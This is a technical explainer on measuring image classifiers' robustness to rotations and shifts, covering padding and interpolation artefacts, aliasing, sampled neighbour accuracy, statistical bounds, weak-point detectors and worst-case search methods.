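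Zhong's team give the further reason that rotation and translation represent "non-linear and linear spatial transformations, respectively". In the usual mathematical sense, rotation around the centre is linear and translation is not. A linear map leaves the point (0, 0) where it is, and doubling a point's coordinates doubles the coordinates of the result. Rotation meets both conditions if the centre is (0, 0), whereas translation moves the centre. The team's wording makes sense if it refers to the parameters. Doubling a shift doubles the distance each pixel moves, but doubling an angle has no such simple effect on the coordinates. A turn of 15 degrees moves the pixel at (10, 0) to the left by 0.34 pixels, and a turn of 30 degrees moves it to the left by 1.34, almost four times as far.

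Rotation and translation can hardly represent all spatial changes, because both keep straight lines straight and preserve the distance between any two points. A wide-angle lens bends straight lines, and a camera that moves sideways changes the distances between objects in the image by shifting near objects more than distant ones.

### Black corners and lost edges

When a real camera tilts, the corners of the new photograph show more of the scene. A program that rotates an existing image has no pixels for those corners, so it fills them with black triangles that no camera would produce. It also cuts off content that may have mattered, such as a bird's beak near the edge. Engstrom's team checked whether this lost content explained their results. They added a black margin around each picture, wide enough to keep all of the original in the frame after any allowed rotation and shift, and trained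 new networks on the padded pictures. The table compares the accuracy of these networks and the normal ones. The last three rows show worst-case scores on the grid.

| Test | CIFAR-10, normal | CIFAR-10, padded | ImageNet, normal | ImageNet, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 92.62% | 91.81% | 75.96% | 73.60% |
| One random rotation and shift | 60.93% | 70.23% | 63.39% | 46.59% |
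| Whole grid | 2.80% | 6.55% | 31.42% | 15.38% |
| Shifts only | 66.17% | 83.38% | 60.42% | 28.03% |
| Rotations only | 24.71% | 12.44% | 44.98% | 23.81% |

Lost content cannot be the main cause of the failures, because the padded networks fail on most pictures even though those pictures lose no content. It seems to matter for shifts of CIFAR-10 pictures, where the margin raised accuracy by 17 points. But keeping all the content did not make the test easier overall, since the margin lowered accuracy for rotations of the same pictures and halved accuracy over the whole grid on ImageNet.

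A possible explanation is that the network comes to rely on the margin itself. A network trained on padded pictures always receives an upright black frame, which the test then tilts or moves. The results without random cropping fit this idea. Random cropping moves the picture around in the frame during training, so a network trained without it receives the black margin in the same place every time. On padded ImageNet pictures, such a network got 8.87% right when the test used shifts alone, compared with 28.03% for the network trained with random crops. Without padding, the gap was smaller (45.17% without random crops and 60.42% with them).

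Engstrom's team also tried filling the empty area with a mirror image of the picture's edge. With one random rotation and shift, the standard CIFAR-10 network had 60.76% accuracy with black fill and 66.42% with mirrored fill. The difference was much larger for networks trained on rotated and shifted pictures. A network trained with black fill got 59.87% on the grid when tested with black fill, but 40.55% with mirrored fill. One trained with mirrored fill got 53.95% with mirrored fill and 41.46% with black. The angles and shifts were the same throughout, so the networks had partly learned to handle a particular border fill. Alternating between the two fills in training mostly removed the gap, giving 56.95% with black fill and 52.60% with mirrored fill.

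Evaluators can avoid having to fill empty corners by turning a square picture 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which only rearranges its pixels. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) used these angles on photographs for this reason in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*. They showed two general-purpose AI models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, photographs paired with rotated copies. Both models named the object correctly in every photograph, but this test was easy because there were only seven possible answers and the models could also see the upright picture. When asked whether one picture could be a rotation of the other, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time and Gemini 92.7%. Tests that use only quarter turns cannot show what happens at 10 degrees, a much more common tilt for a camera.

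### Interpolation blur

Averaging neighbouring pixels blurs an image by an amount that depends on where the new pixels fall relative to the old ones. Shifting the image by a whole pixel copies every value exactly. Shifting it by half a pixel makes each new value the average of two old ones, which turns the one-pixel black and white columns mentioned earlier into a uniform grey. Rotating the same columns by a small angle leaves them crisp where new pixels fall on old ones and grey where they fall in between, which creates broad bands that were not in the original image.

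A camera's lens and sensor blur the scene when it takes a photograph, and the camera can also produce false bands from fine patterns. The program then adds a second round of these effects. On Engstrom's grid for small pictures, a shift of 1.5 pixels blurs the picture but a shift of 3 pixels does not, so a classifier that is sensitive to blur could fail on the smaller shift and pass the larger one.

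Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, found that the method used to shift an image can change which classifier looks better. They tested several vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into square patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. In one test, they moved a cropping window across the picture by up to 6 pixels, so new content entered on one side. In the other, they shifted the picture by fractions of a pixel with bilinear interpolation. Both tests used the worst-case score. The plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy in the cropping test, but did better with interpolated shifts than three designs that borrow ideas from older networks.

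### Why one pixel can change the answer

Shifting an image by one pixel needs no interpolation and replaces only a thin strip at the edge, but it can still change a classifier's predicted label. Azulay and Weiss shifted each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel and checked whether the label changed. In one test, they moved a cropping window within a larger picture. In another, they shrank the picture to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background 224 pixels wide and moved it there. They repeated the second test with a background filled in from the colours at the picture's edge.

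For one version of ResNet-50, the label changed in 6.1% of cases with the moving crop and in 20% with the black background. For another version, it changed in 14% and 29%. Much of the gap between the two methods seems to come from the size of the pictures rather than the black border. When Azulay and Weiss used the same background but kept the picture close to its usual size, the label changed in about 10% of cases, compared with about 30% at 100 pixels.

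These results were surprising because the networks were convolutional, and many researchers had expected convolutional networks to handle shifts automatically. A convolutional network passes small pattern detectors over the whole picture. If it kept every response, shifting the picture would shift the responses by the same amount, and adding them up at the end would give the same total. But to save computation, most of these networks keep only every second response at several stages. A detector that responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre then registers an eye on an even-numbered pixel and misses one on an odd-numbered pixel. Azulay and Weiss tested one network, InceptionResNetV2, in which these stages together keep one position in 60 along each axis. They therefore expect its output to stay exactly the same for only one shift in 3,600.

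This problem, in which samples taken too far apart misrepresent fine detail, is known as aliasing. The textbook remedy is to blur a signal before thinning it out, but Azulay and Weiss show with a small example why this is not enough in a neural network. One row of seven numbers has a single 1 in the middle, and a second row has the 1 moved one place to the left. Blurring turns them into (0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0). Keeping every second number gives (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0), which both add up to 8. But neural networks also contain thresholds, and if the next step sets every number below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6. Networks with added blurring still changed their label in about 15% of cases when a small picture moved by one pixel on a black background.

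Aliasing inside the network affects photographs from a slightly moved camera just as it affects digitally shifted images, so small shifts are a fair test of a real weakness.

Newer designs reduce this weakness but do not always remove it. Michaeli and Soudry tested the vision transformer XCiT-Small, which classified 82.0% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. When it had to get every whole-pixel shift of up to 6 pixels right, its accuracy fell to 70.9%. A version that chooses more carefully which responses to keep scored 81.3% with and without these shifts, but fell to 78.2% with half-pixel steps. Their own version, which suppresses aliasing throughout the network, went from 81.8% to 81.3% with whole-pixel steps and 81.1% with half-pixel steps, but took 487 hours to train instead of 69.

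These tests used cyclic shifts, in which the columns that leave the frame on one side reappear on the other. Cyclic shifts need no fill and lose no content, and engineers can build networks whose output provably doesn't change under them, but moving a real camera doesn't produce cyclic shifts. Shifman and Weiss tested a convolutional network with such a guarantee on realistic one-pixel shifts, where a new column of the scene enters the picture. They used the network's internal description of each picture to find its best match among 1,300 other pictures. At least one of the shifts changed the best match for about one test picture in ten, compared with almost four in ten for DINOv2, which has no such guarantee. The convolutional network's predicted label changed less often, for 2.7% of the pictures.

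A network's training also affects how it handles shifts. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained seven networks on small objects that always appeared at the left edge of a black background, then moved the objects elsewhere. When trained from scratch, only DenseNet-121 recognised most of the moved objects consistently. All seven did better if they had first been trained on ImageNet, where random cropping moves objects around. Networks that recognised a set of 3D objects anywhere in the frame with at least 95% accuracy dropped to about 80% after further training with the same objects in one place.

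### Rotations and shifts on recent networks

In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) still found losses from both kinds of change when they tested two convolutional networks on transformed ImageNet pictures. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 80.34% to 72.58% for shifts produced by cropping and to 67.65% for rotations. The accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a newer design, fell from 83.75% to 78.07% for shifts and to 75.38% for rotations. Changes of size, which Engstrom's family leaves out, lowered each network's accuracy by about 5 points. The size of each drop depends on how far the pictures were shifted, rotated or resized, so these figures do not show that rotation is harder in general.

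Making a network more robust to shifts does not necessarily make it more robust to rotations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* reports that averaging a network's responses over the whole image made it much more robust to shifts but did not significantly help with rotations or changes of size. The unmodified network was more stable under rotation than one of the modified versions.

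*What DINO saw* (2026) found a similar difference between shifts and rotations when DINOv2 was tested on a different task, marking which parts of a picture belong to which object. The score measures how well the marked areas overlap the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.762 for unaltered pictures, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a quarter turn. Neither change adds black corners or blur, so the drop after the quarter turn comes from the rotation itself.

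## Averaging over a sample of variants

Instead of testing a fixed grid of rotations and shifts, an evaluator can draw variants at random and count how many the classifier labels correctly. Zhong and colleagues call the result neighbour accuracy. It is the share of correct labels among the $m$ sampled variants and the original image:

$$A(x) = \frac{\text{number of correct labels}}{m + 1}$$

If a classifier labels an image and four of its five variants correctly, the neighbour accuracy is 5/6, or 83.3%. If it mislabels another image and four of that image's five variants, the neighbour accuracy is 1/6, or 16.7%. An image is a weak point if its neighbour accuracy is below a cutoff, and the team use cutoffs of 0.75 and 0.50. At either cutoff, the first image is strong and the second is weak.

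The original image makes up a sixth of the score in this example, but less than 2% with 50 variants, which the team used for most of its results. Neighbour accuracy is then practically an estimate of the average robustness defined earlier, with all angles and shifts in the range weighted equally.

### How many variants to draw

Each random variant is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with an unknown probability $p$. The share of correct answers among $m$ variants typically differs from $p$ by about one standard error, which is

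$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

With $p = 0.75$ and 50 variants, the standard error is about 0.06, so images near the cutoff can easily end up on the wrong side. An image with a true value of 0.80 falls below 0.75 if the classifier gets 13 or more of the 50 variants wrong, which happens about one time in five. An image with a true value of 0.70 passes as strong slightly more often.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that holds whatever $p$ is. If $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers in the sample and $\varepsilon$ the error that the evaluator will accept, then

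$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which requires $m = \ln 40 / (2 \times 0.05^2)$, or 738 variants. This number is conservative, and about 290 would be enough if $p$ were known to be near 0.75. An error of at most 0.01 requires 18,445 variants.

These numbers are for a single image. If an evaluator computes such a range for each of 10,000 test images, up to 500 of the ranges may miss the true value. To be 95% confident that all the ranges are right, the evaluator can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the images, which raises the number of variants needed per image from 738 to 2,580. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same correction, called a union bound, for the scores of the different classes.

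When the classifier makes no mistakes in the sample, the standard error is zero, although the classifier may still fail on other variants. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem by using exact binomial probabilities. For 50 correct answers out of 50, it gives a range from 0.93 to 1 for the accuracy. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), which studies geometric and semantic changes to images, uses this interval for all its confidence bounds.

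Estimating the average over a whole test set takes far fewer variants per image, because the errors for different images largely cancel. With 10,000 test images, one random variant per image gives an average with a standard error of at most 0.005. Fifty variants per image are plenty for comparing two networks, but too few to tell whether a borderline image falls above or below a cutoff.

### Weak points in three datasets

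Zhong's team trained three types of network, a VGG, a ResNet and a Wide ResNet (which has more pattern detectors in each layer), on each of three datasets. They tested all nine networks on the random rotations and shifts described earlier. The table's shares of weak points are approximate, calculated from the hits, false alarms and scores that the paper reports for one of its detectors.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, variants | Weak points at 0.75 |
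|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 89.0% | 75.5% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 89.3% | 68.5% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 90.6% | 74.8% | 40% |
| SVHN | VGG | 94.5% | 78.1% | 34% |
| SVHN | ResNet | 95.3% | 78.9% | 34% |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 95.2% | 81% | 27% |
| Fashion-MNIST | VGG | 93.4% | 61.1% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet | 93.5% | 63.0% | 65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wide ResNet | 93.6% | 64.2% | 63% |

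The paper's headline figure is 42%, the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a neighbour accuracy below 0.75, which matches the average of the three networks. The share below 0.50 is 20%. For training images, the shares are only slightly lower, at 40% and 16%.

Standard accuracy is a poor predictor of these differences. The VGG and the ResNet are almost equally accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, but the ResNet has many more weak points. The Fashion-MNIST networks do well on unaltered pictures but worst on variants. The lack of shifted pictures in their training data cannot fully explain this, because the SVHN networks were also trained without them.

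All nine networks are small and date from 2020. In Shifman and Weiss's 2024 test of a DINOv2 classifier, described earlier, failures were also concentrated in a minority of images.

The team also asked whether the same images are weak for different networks. Between any two networks, neighbour accuracy changed by less than 0.2 for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, 76% of Fashion-MNIST images and 81% of SVHN images. They conclude that robustness seems to be an intrinsic property of the image. That conclusion is too strong for CIFAR-10, where neighbour accuracy changed by 0.2 or more for 40% of images, too many for sampling error alone to explain. The team also report high correlations between networks in the number of images at each level of neighbour accuracy, but this doesn't show that the same images are weak, because two networks can have equally many weak images without sharing them.

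Images that are weak for every network are a problem for differential testing, which looks for mistakes by running several networks and checking where they disagree. If all the networks make the same mistake, this method misses it.

### Closeness to class boundaries

To find out what weak points have in common, the team looked at the output of each network's second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that describes the image. For each class, they took the median of every number in the list to get a class centre. They then computed the ratio

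$$r = \frac{\text{distance to the centre of the image's own class}}{\text{distance to the nearest other class centre}}$$

A typical member of a class has a low ratio, and an image halfway between two classes has a ratio of 1. At the 0.75 cutoff, the average ratio for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 was 0.80 for weak points and 0.56 for strong ones. The two groups differed by more than half a standard deviation in 17 of the 18 combinations of dataset, network and cutoff.

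Weak points therefore tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. This is partly expected, because the weak group includes most of the images that the network mislabels even when unchanged (about one in ten for CIFAR-10). The network presumably places many of these closer to the wrong class.

Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, point out that a changed label near a boundary may not be a fault, since the correct label has to change somewhere. Their tool draws a norm ball around each of many correctly classified images. Where the balls of two images with different labels overlap, it treats the correct label as uncertain and reports no faults there. This precaution is sensible for large pixel changes but matters less for moderate rotations, because a moderately rotated image of a bird should still be labeled "bird", even if the network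 places it near "airplane".

### Two detectors for weak points

Zhong's team wanted to warn users about weak points while a classifier is running, when nobody has supplied the correct label. Their black-box detector needs only the classifier's answers. It makes 15 random variants of the incoming picture, runs the classifier on them and measures how far the answers agree, using the Simpson diversity index:

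$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes and $p_i$ is the share of answers that name class $i$. If two of five answers are A and three are B, the index is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$. If two are A, two are B and one is C, the index is 0.36. Despite the name, a high index means little diversity, and full agreement gives 1. The fragile bird from the first section has a neighbour accuracy of 0.49 and an index of 0.36, and the stable bird scores 1 on both. Excluding images with perfect neighbour accuracy, the rank correlation between the index and neighbour accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.98 across the nine networks.

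The detector marks a picture as weak if the index is below a threshold, which the team set using images with known labels. The index measures only how much the labels agree across angles, so a picture that gets the same wrong label at every angle counts as strong.

The white-box detector needs access to the network's internals and training data. It is a small neural network that takes the second-to-last layer's output for an image and predicts whether the image is weak. The team used 50 variants of each original training image to label it weak or strong, then trained the detector on the originals with these labels. Once trained, the detector needs no variants of new images.

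The team scored both detectors with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are really weak) and recall (the share of weak images that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table gives the average and highest F1 over the nine networks. The last two rows are simple alternatives. One flags images on which the classifier has low confidence, and the other flags randomly chosen images, as many as the black-box detector flags.

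| Method | Average, cutoff 0.75 | Highest, cutoff 0.75 | Average, cutoff 0.50 | Highest, cutoff 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box detector | 96.5% | 99.1% | 72.9% | 85.7% |
| White-box detector | 76.9% | 91.4% | 61.1% | 79.1% |
| Low confidence | 25.7% | 43.9% | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Random choice | 46.6% | 71.1% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

Low confidence is a reliable sign that an image is weak, but many weak images don't show it. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, 1,218 of the 1,424 images flagged for low confidence were weak, but they made up only about a quarter of all weak images. Classifiers often label an upright picture correctly and confidently, then fail on its variants.

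F1 also depends on how common weak points are. Both detectors scored highest on Fashion-MNIST, where about two thirds of the images are weak and random choice already reaches 63% to 71% at the 0.75 cutoff.

The black-box detector's drop between the two cutoffs is probably due to the index itself. With ten classes, an index of 0.6 means the most common label has 72% to 77% of the answers. If that label is correct, the index almost determines whether neighbour accuracy is above 0.75. At an index of 0.4, the label's share has a wider range, from 44% to 62%, so the index does not determine whether neighbour accuracy is above 0.50.

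Both detectors worked with fairly few variants. For CIFAR-10, at the 0.50 cutoff, the white-box detector's F1 was 49.0% with 6 variants per training image, 57.2% with 25, 58.1% with 50 and 58.2% with 200. Errors in individual training labels seem to do little harm when the detector learns from 50,000 labels. For the black-box detector, the correlation between the index and neighbour accuracy passed 0.8 in every setting with 15 variants and rose slowly after that. Making and classifying 15 variants took less than half a millisecond per image. However, 15 variants give only a crude measurement of a single image, with a standard error of about 0.11 at the 0.75 cutoff.

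The black-box detector scores so well partly because its test is so similar to the one it predicts. It uses the classifier's answers on 15 rotated and shifted copies of each picture to predict neighbour accuracy, which is measured on a larger set of copies made within the same limits. The paper does not say whether the two sets were separate, and any overlap would raise the score further. The result shows that a short test without labels can replace a longer one with labels, but not that the flagged pictures are also weak against blur or snow. To find out, the team would have had to flag pictures using rotations and then check them with a different transformation family.

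The white-box detector's result has a similar limit because the detector learned what counts as weak from rotations and shifts, even though it does not rotate the incoming picture.

### Rain and fog on driving models

The team did test the white-box detector with other transformations, but on a different task. They used three existing networks that steer a simulated car. For each camera picture, they added artificial rain to half of the variants and artificial fog to the other half. These networks return a steering angle instead of a label, so the team counted an angle as correct if its error was within three times the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures.

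For one of the networks, 45.8% of the pictures it handled correctly had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75. The white-box detector's F1 for this network was 78.9%, compared with 58.6% for random choice. For the second and third networks, the detector scored 54.1% and 41.7%, and random choice scored 19.3% and 14.6%. When the cutoff was 0.50 instead of 0.75, the detector's average F1 across the three networks fell from 58.2% to 47.9%.

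These results show that the method can work for rain and fog if the detector learns from rainy and foggy variants, but not that a detector trained on rotations would recognise pictures that are weak in rain. The team could not use the black-box detector because two steering angles are almost never exactly equal, so the index would be the same for every picture. They also considered this detector too slow for a moving car.

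Zhong's team acknowledge that there are many more natural variations, such as brightness and snow. They argue that rotation and translation are representative of spatial changes, and that all four of their transformations were widely used in earlier studies. Wide use is weak evidence that the transformations represent the variation that will occur in camera images. The team also list the choice of how many variants to use as a limitation, and suggest confidence intervals for neighbour accuracy as future work.

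### Probabilistic robustness

Much of the statistical work on such averages uses the term "probabilistic robustness" for the probability that a classifier's answer is correct, or stays the same, when its input changes at random. Zhao lists 15 papers that evaluate it. Twelve add random noise to pixels within a norm ball, one changes characters in the text given to an image generator, and only two apply transformations such as rotation to images. Methods that only count right and wrong answers work equally well for noise and rotations, but most published scores are for noise.

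PRBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, also uses noise. It draws 100 random changes per test image from a uniform, Gaussian or Laplace distribution and keeps every pixel value within a fixed distance of the original. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, this distance is about 0.03, 0.08, 0.1 or 0.12 for most datasets.

A ResNet-18 with standard training labelled 94.85% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its average robustness to uniform noise was 97.64% at a distance of 0.03 and 47.07% at 0.12. With Laplace noise, its average robustness at 0.12 was 29.79%, so the weighting of the variants can matter a lot. A network trained on worst-case changes labelled fewer of the unaltered images correctly (83.83%), but its average robustness to uniform noise was higher, at 99.63% for a distance of 0.03 and 94.85% for 0.12.

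PRBench averages only over images that the network classifies correctly without noise, whereas neighbour accuracy includes all images. This choice can reverse a ranking. If a misclassified image counts as a failure, the standard network scores about 92.6% at a distance of 0.03 and the other network about 83.5%. Zhang's team argue that stability has no value when the answer is wrong, and cite a paper which holds that a misclassified image should have a robustness of 0. But scoring these images 0 would lower the average, which leaving them out, as PRBench does, avoids.

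PRBench also reports the share of correctly labelled images whose average robustness is at least 90%, 95% or 99%. Zhong's share of weak points is similar, but it covers all images and counts those below a cutoff of 75%. PRBench's 99% cutoff allows one failure in 100 samples, so an image on which the network really fails 2% of the time will pass in about 40% of tests. For this reason, Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, criticise judging images by averages of 100 samples.

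### Failures too rare for plain sampling

If a classifier fails on one variant in 10,000, a sample of 100 will usually contain no failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that measuring a failure probability of $10^{-r}$ with an error of about 10% takes $10^{r+2}$ samples. For one failure in 10,000, this means a million variants of a single image.

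Multilevel splitting needs far fewer. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, introduced it for neural networks. The method needs a number $g$ that shows how close a variant comes to failure. For a classifier, this can be the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that the label is wrong once $g$ rises above zero. The evaluator chooses increasing levels $\ell_0 < \ell_1 < \dots < \ell_K$, where every variant is above the first level and only failures are above the last. The failure probability is then a product of larger probabilities, which are easier to measure:

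$$P(\text{failure}) = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1} P\big(g \ge \ell_{k+1} \mid g \ge \ell_k\big)$$

The program draws a set of variants, keeps those that reach the next level, and refills the set with slightly altered copies of them. It repeats this until the last level. At each stage it records the share of variants that advanced, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes for failures in communication networks. If one variant in ten advances at each of four stages, the failure probability is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 variants per stage, the program needs a few thousand runs instead of a million, plus those used to alter the copies.

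Levels that are too far apart may leave no surviving variants. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes an adaptive version in which the program uses the variants to set each level, for example so that a fixed fraction always survives.

All the papers on Zhao's list that use multilevel splitting apply it to pixel noise. Zhong's networks fail so often on rotations and shifts that plain sampling is enough. Splitting would be useful for a much more robust network in a camera that takes millions of pictures.

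### Averages of the worst variants

An ordinary average can hide a small group of variants on which the classifier does very badly. Tail measures look only at this group. They usually start from the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of variants, such as the worst 5%. *It begins with a boundary* (2023) gives the general formula, which in this notation is

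$$\text{CVaR}_\rho = \inf_{\alpha}\left(\alpha + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L - \alpha,\, 0)]}{\rho}\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss on a random variant and $\alpha$ is a loss level that the formula adjusts to get the smallest result. A related measure is the loss that at most a fraction $\rho$ of variants exceed. CVaR is never lower than this, because it averages the losses in the tail. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, therefore use CVaR as a cautious substitute when they test trained networks.

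If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, CVaR equals the failure rate divided by $\rho$, up to a maximum of 1. With $\rho$ at 5%, an image with 2% of its variants misclassified scores 0.4, and one with 5% or more misclassified scores 1. For a single image, CVaR with this loss adds no information beyond neighbour accuracy. CVaR becomes more informative with a graded loss, which distinguishes a narrow mistake from a confident one.

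### Guarantees for averages

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the allowable transformations determine which variations a certificate covers. Even a perfect certificate for rotations would therefore not cover fog. A guarantee for an average also depends on how the variations are weighted. Wang and colleagues found that, for noise, a less favourable distribution can give a much lower average.

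The two papers on Zhao's list that use image transformations both derive guarantees from random samples. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) uses an adaptive form of Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability of failure under colour shifts and geometric changes. The ordinary inequality applies to a sample size fixed in advance, so an evaluator who checks the results repeatedly and chooses when to stop loses the guarantee. The adaptive form allows repeated checks, so the evaluator can use fewer samples when the answer is clear early.

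Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, use more than the count of right and wrong answers. For each sampled variant, they measure $Z$, the largest change in the probability that the network gives to any class. As long as $Z$ is less than half the gap between the two most probable classes, the label cannot change. If $d$ is that half-gap, then for any positive $t$

$$P(Z \ge d) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]}{e^{td}}$$

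The program estimates the right-hand side from the samples and chooses the $t$ that makes it smallest. It repeats the estimate several times, keeps the largest result and adds a safety factor, because a sample may give too low a value by chance. Unlike a simple count, this method takes into account how close each variant came to changing the label. The bound can be too pessimistic, since the label often stays the same after a change larger than $d$. The method was still in use in January 2026, when *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* applied it to compressed networks.

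*BaB-prob* (2025) analyses the network's internal calculations to check whether a correct answer keeps a required margin with at least a set probability under small Gaussian noise. It divides the problem into cases according to the inputs of individual neurons. It estimates the probabilities of these cases by sampling, so its final decision also comes with a confidence level.

Mu and Lim recommend an exact binomial test for each image. To show that a classifier fails on no more than a share $\kappa$ of an image's variants, the evaluator draws $n$ variants, counts the $k$ failures and computes the probability of seeing so few if the true failure rate were $\kappa$:

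$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} \kappa^i (1-\kappa)^{n-i}$$

If this is below 0.05, the image passes with 95% confidence. With Zhong's 50 variants and 0.75 cutoff, where $\kappa$ is 0.25, an image passes as strong if the classifier labels at least 43 variants correctly. The reverse test classes an image as weak if at most 31 are correct. If 32 to 42 are correct, neither test is conclusive, and the evaluator has to draw more variants. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% takes 299 variants, all labeled correctly.

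Mu and Lim prefer this test to the Agresti–Coull interval, an approximation they consider unreliable for small samples and for failure rates near 0 or 1. In their example of 2 failures in 30 samples, the approximation puts the failure rate above 1.5%. They read this as support for a rate of at most 1%, but it is evidence against it. An exact test for a rate above 1% agrees with the approximation, so the example does not show a conflict between the two methods.

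They also combine the results for many images into upper and lower bounds on the average robustness over all images that the test set represents. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, the best of six networks had a lower bound of just over 90.6%. With these bounds, an evaluator can combine sampled results with mathematical proofs for individual images. An evaluator who wants only the average can more simply estimate it by repeatedly drawing a random image and one random variant of it. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 such pairs give the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

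## Searching for the worst variant

An image passes a worst-case test only if the classifier labels every variant in the tested set correctly. VeriVis can test every variant because its rounding rule leaves a finite list of images. With interpolation, evaluators either try some of the variants or prove a result that covers all of them. For one CIFAR-10 network and one set of rotations and shifts, measured worst-case accuracy was 63% with one search method and 3% with another.

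### Why an incomplete search overstates robustness

Let $N$ be the full set of variants of an image and $S$ the variants that the search actually tries. Since $S$ is part of $N$,

$$\min_{x' \in N} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y] \;\le\; \min_{x' \in S} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y]$$

If the classifier fails on a variant in $S$, both sides are 0. If it gets all of $S$ right, the right-hand side is 1, but the left-hand side is still 0 if it fails on an untried variant. Averaging over the test images preserves the inequality, so an incomplete search can overestimate worst-case accuracy but never underestimate it.

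Mu and Lim add that the size of the error depends on both the search and the network, so even a ranking of networks may be wrong. This happened when Engstrom's team compared a standard MNIST network with one trained to withstand small pixel changes. Under a gradient search, the second network looked slightly better, with 81.23% accuracy against 79.84%. When the team searched the whole grid, its accuracy was 1.20%, against 26.02% for the standard network.

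### Keeping the worst of k random draws

The simplest search draws $k$ variants at random and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. This worst-of-$k$ search needs only the classifier's outputs. If it finds a variant on which the classifier fails, anyone can check the failure. Otherwise, it shows only that the classifier didn't fail on any of the $k$ variants drawn.

The chance of missing a failure is easy to derive. Suppose the classifier mislabels a share $q$ of an image's variants. One random draw misses them with probability $1 - q$. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and all $k$ draws miss with probability

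$$(1-q)^k$$

If the classifier fails on one variant in twenty ($q = 0.05$), the image still passes a worst-of-10 test about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Getting the chance of a miss below 5% takes 59 draws. For small $q$, the number needed is roughly $3/q$, so a failure on one variant in a thousand takes about 3,000 draws to catch with the same reliability.

### Grid search

A grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced parameter values, such as the 775 combinations of rotation and shift described earlier. It gives the same result each time and, like random drawing, works without access to the network's internals.

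Whether a grid finds a failing region depends on the region's shape as well as its size. On the small pictures, the grid contains horizontal shifts of -3, -1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels. A classifier could fail at every rightward shift between 0.2 and 1.3 pixels, whatever the angle and vertical shift, and none of the 775 grid points would fall in that region. The region makes up 18% of the range, so ten random draws would find a failure 87% of the time. A grid works better for compact regions, because it always finds a failing block that spans at least 2 degrees of rotation and 1.5 pixels of both horizontal and vertical shift. Such a block can be as small as 0.2% of the range, and 775 random draws would miss it about one time in five.

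The ImageNet grid is much coarser in pixels. Its five shifts between -24 and 24 are 12 pixels apart, although a shift of a single pixel can change the predicted label. Because the grid can miss the worst shift, its worst-case accuracies are probably still too high.

### Gradient search

A gradient search uses the network's internals to choose which angle and shifts to try next. With bilinear interpolation, pixel values change mostly smoothly as the angle and shifts change, so a program can calculate how the loss would respond to a slightly larger angle or shift. The search starts from a random point in the range and repeatedly changes the angle and the two shifts in the direction that raises the loss. Engstrom and colleagues used 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter range.

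This approach is the usual one for norm balls, where it works well, but it did badly on rotations and shifts. The table shows the accuracy of three standard networks from 2017 under each search.

| Search | Effort per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered picture) | 1 run | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random variant | 1 run | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
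| Gradient search | 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 | 10 runs | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid | 775 runs | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

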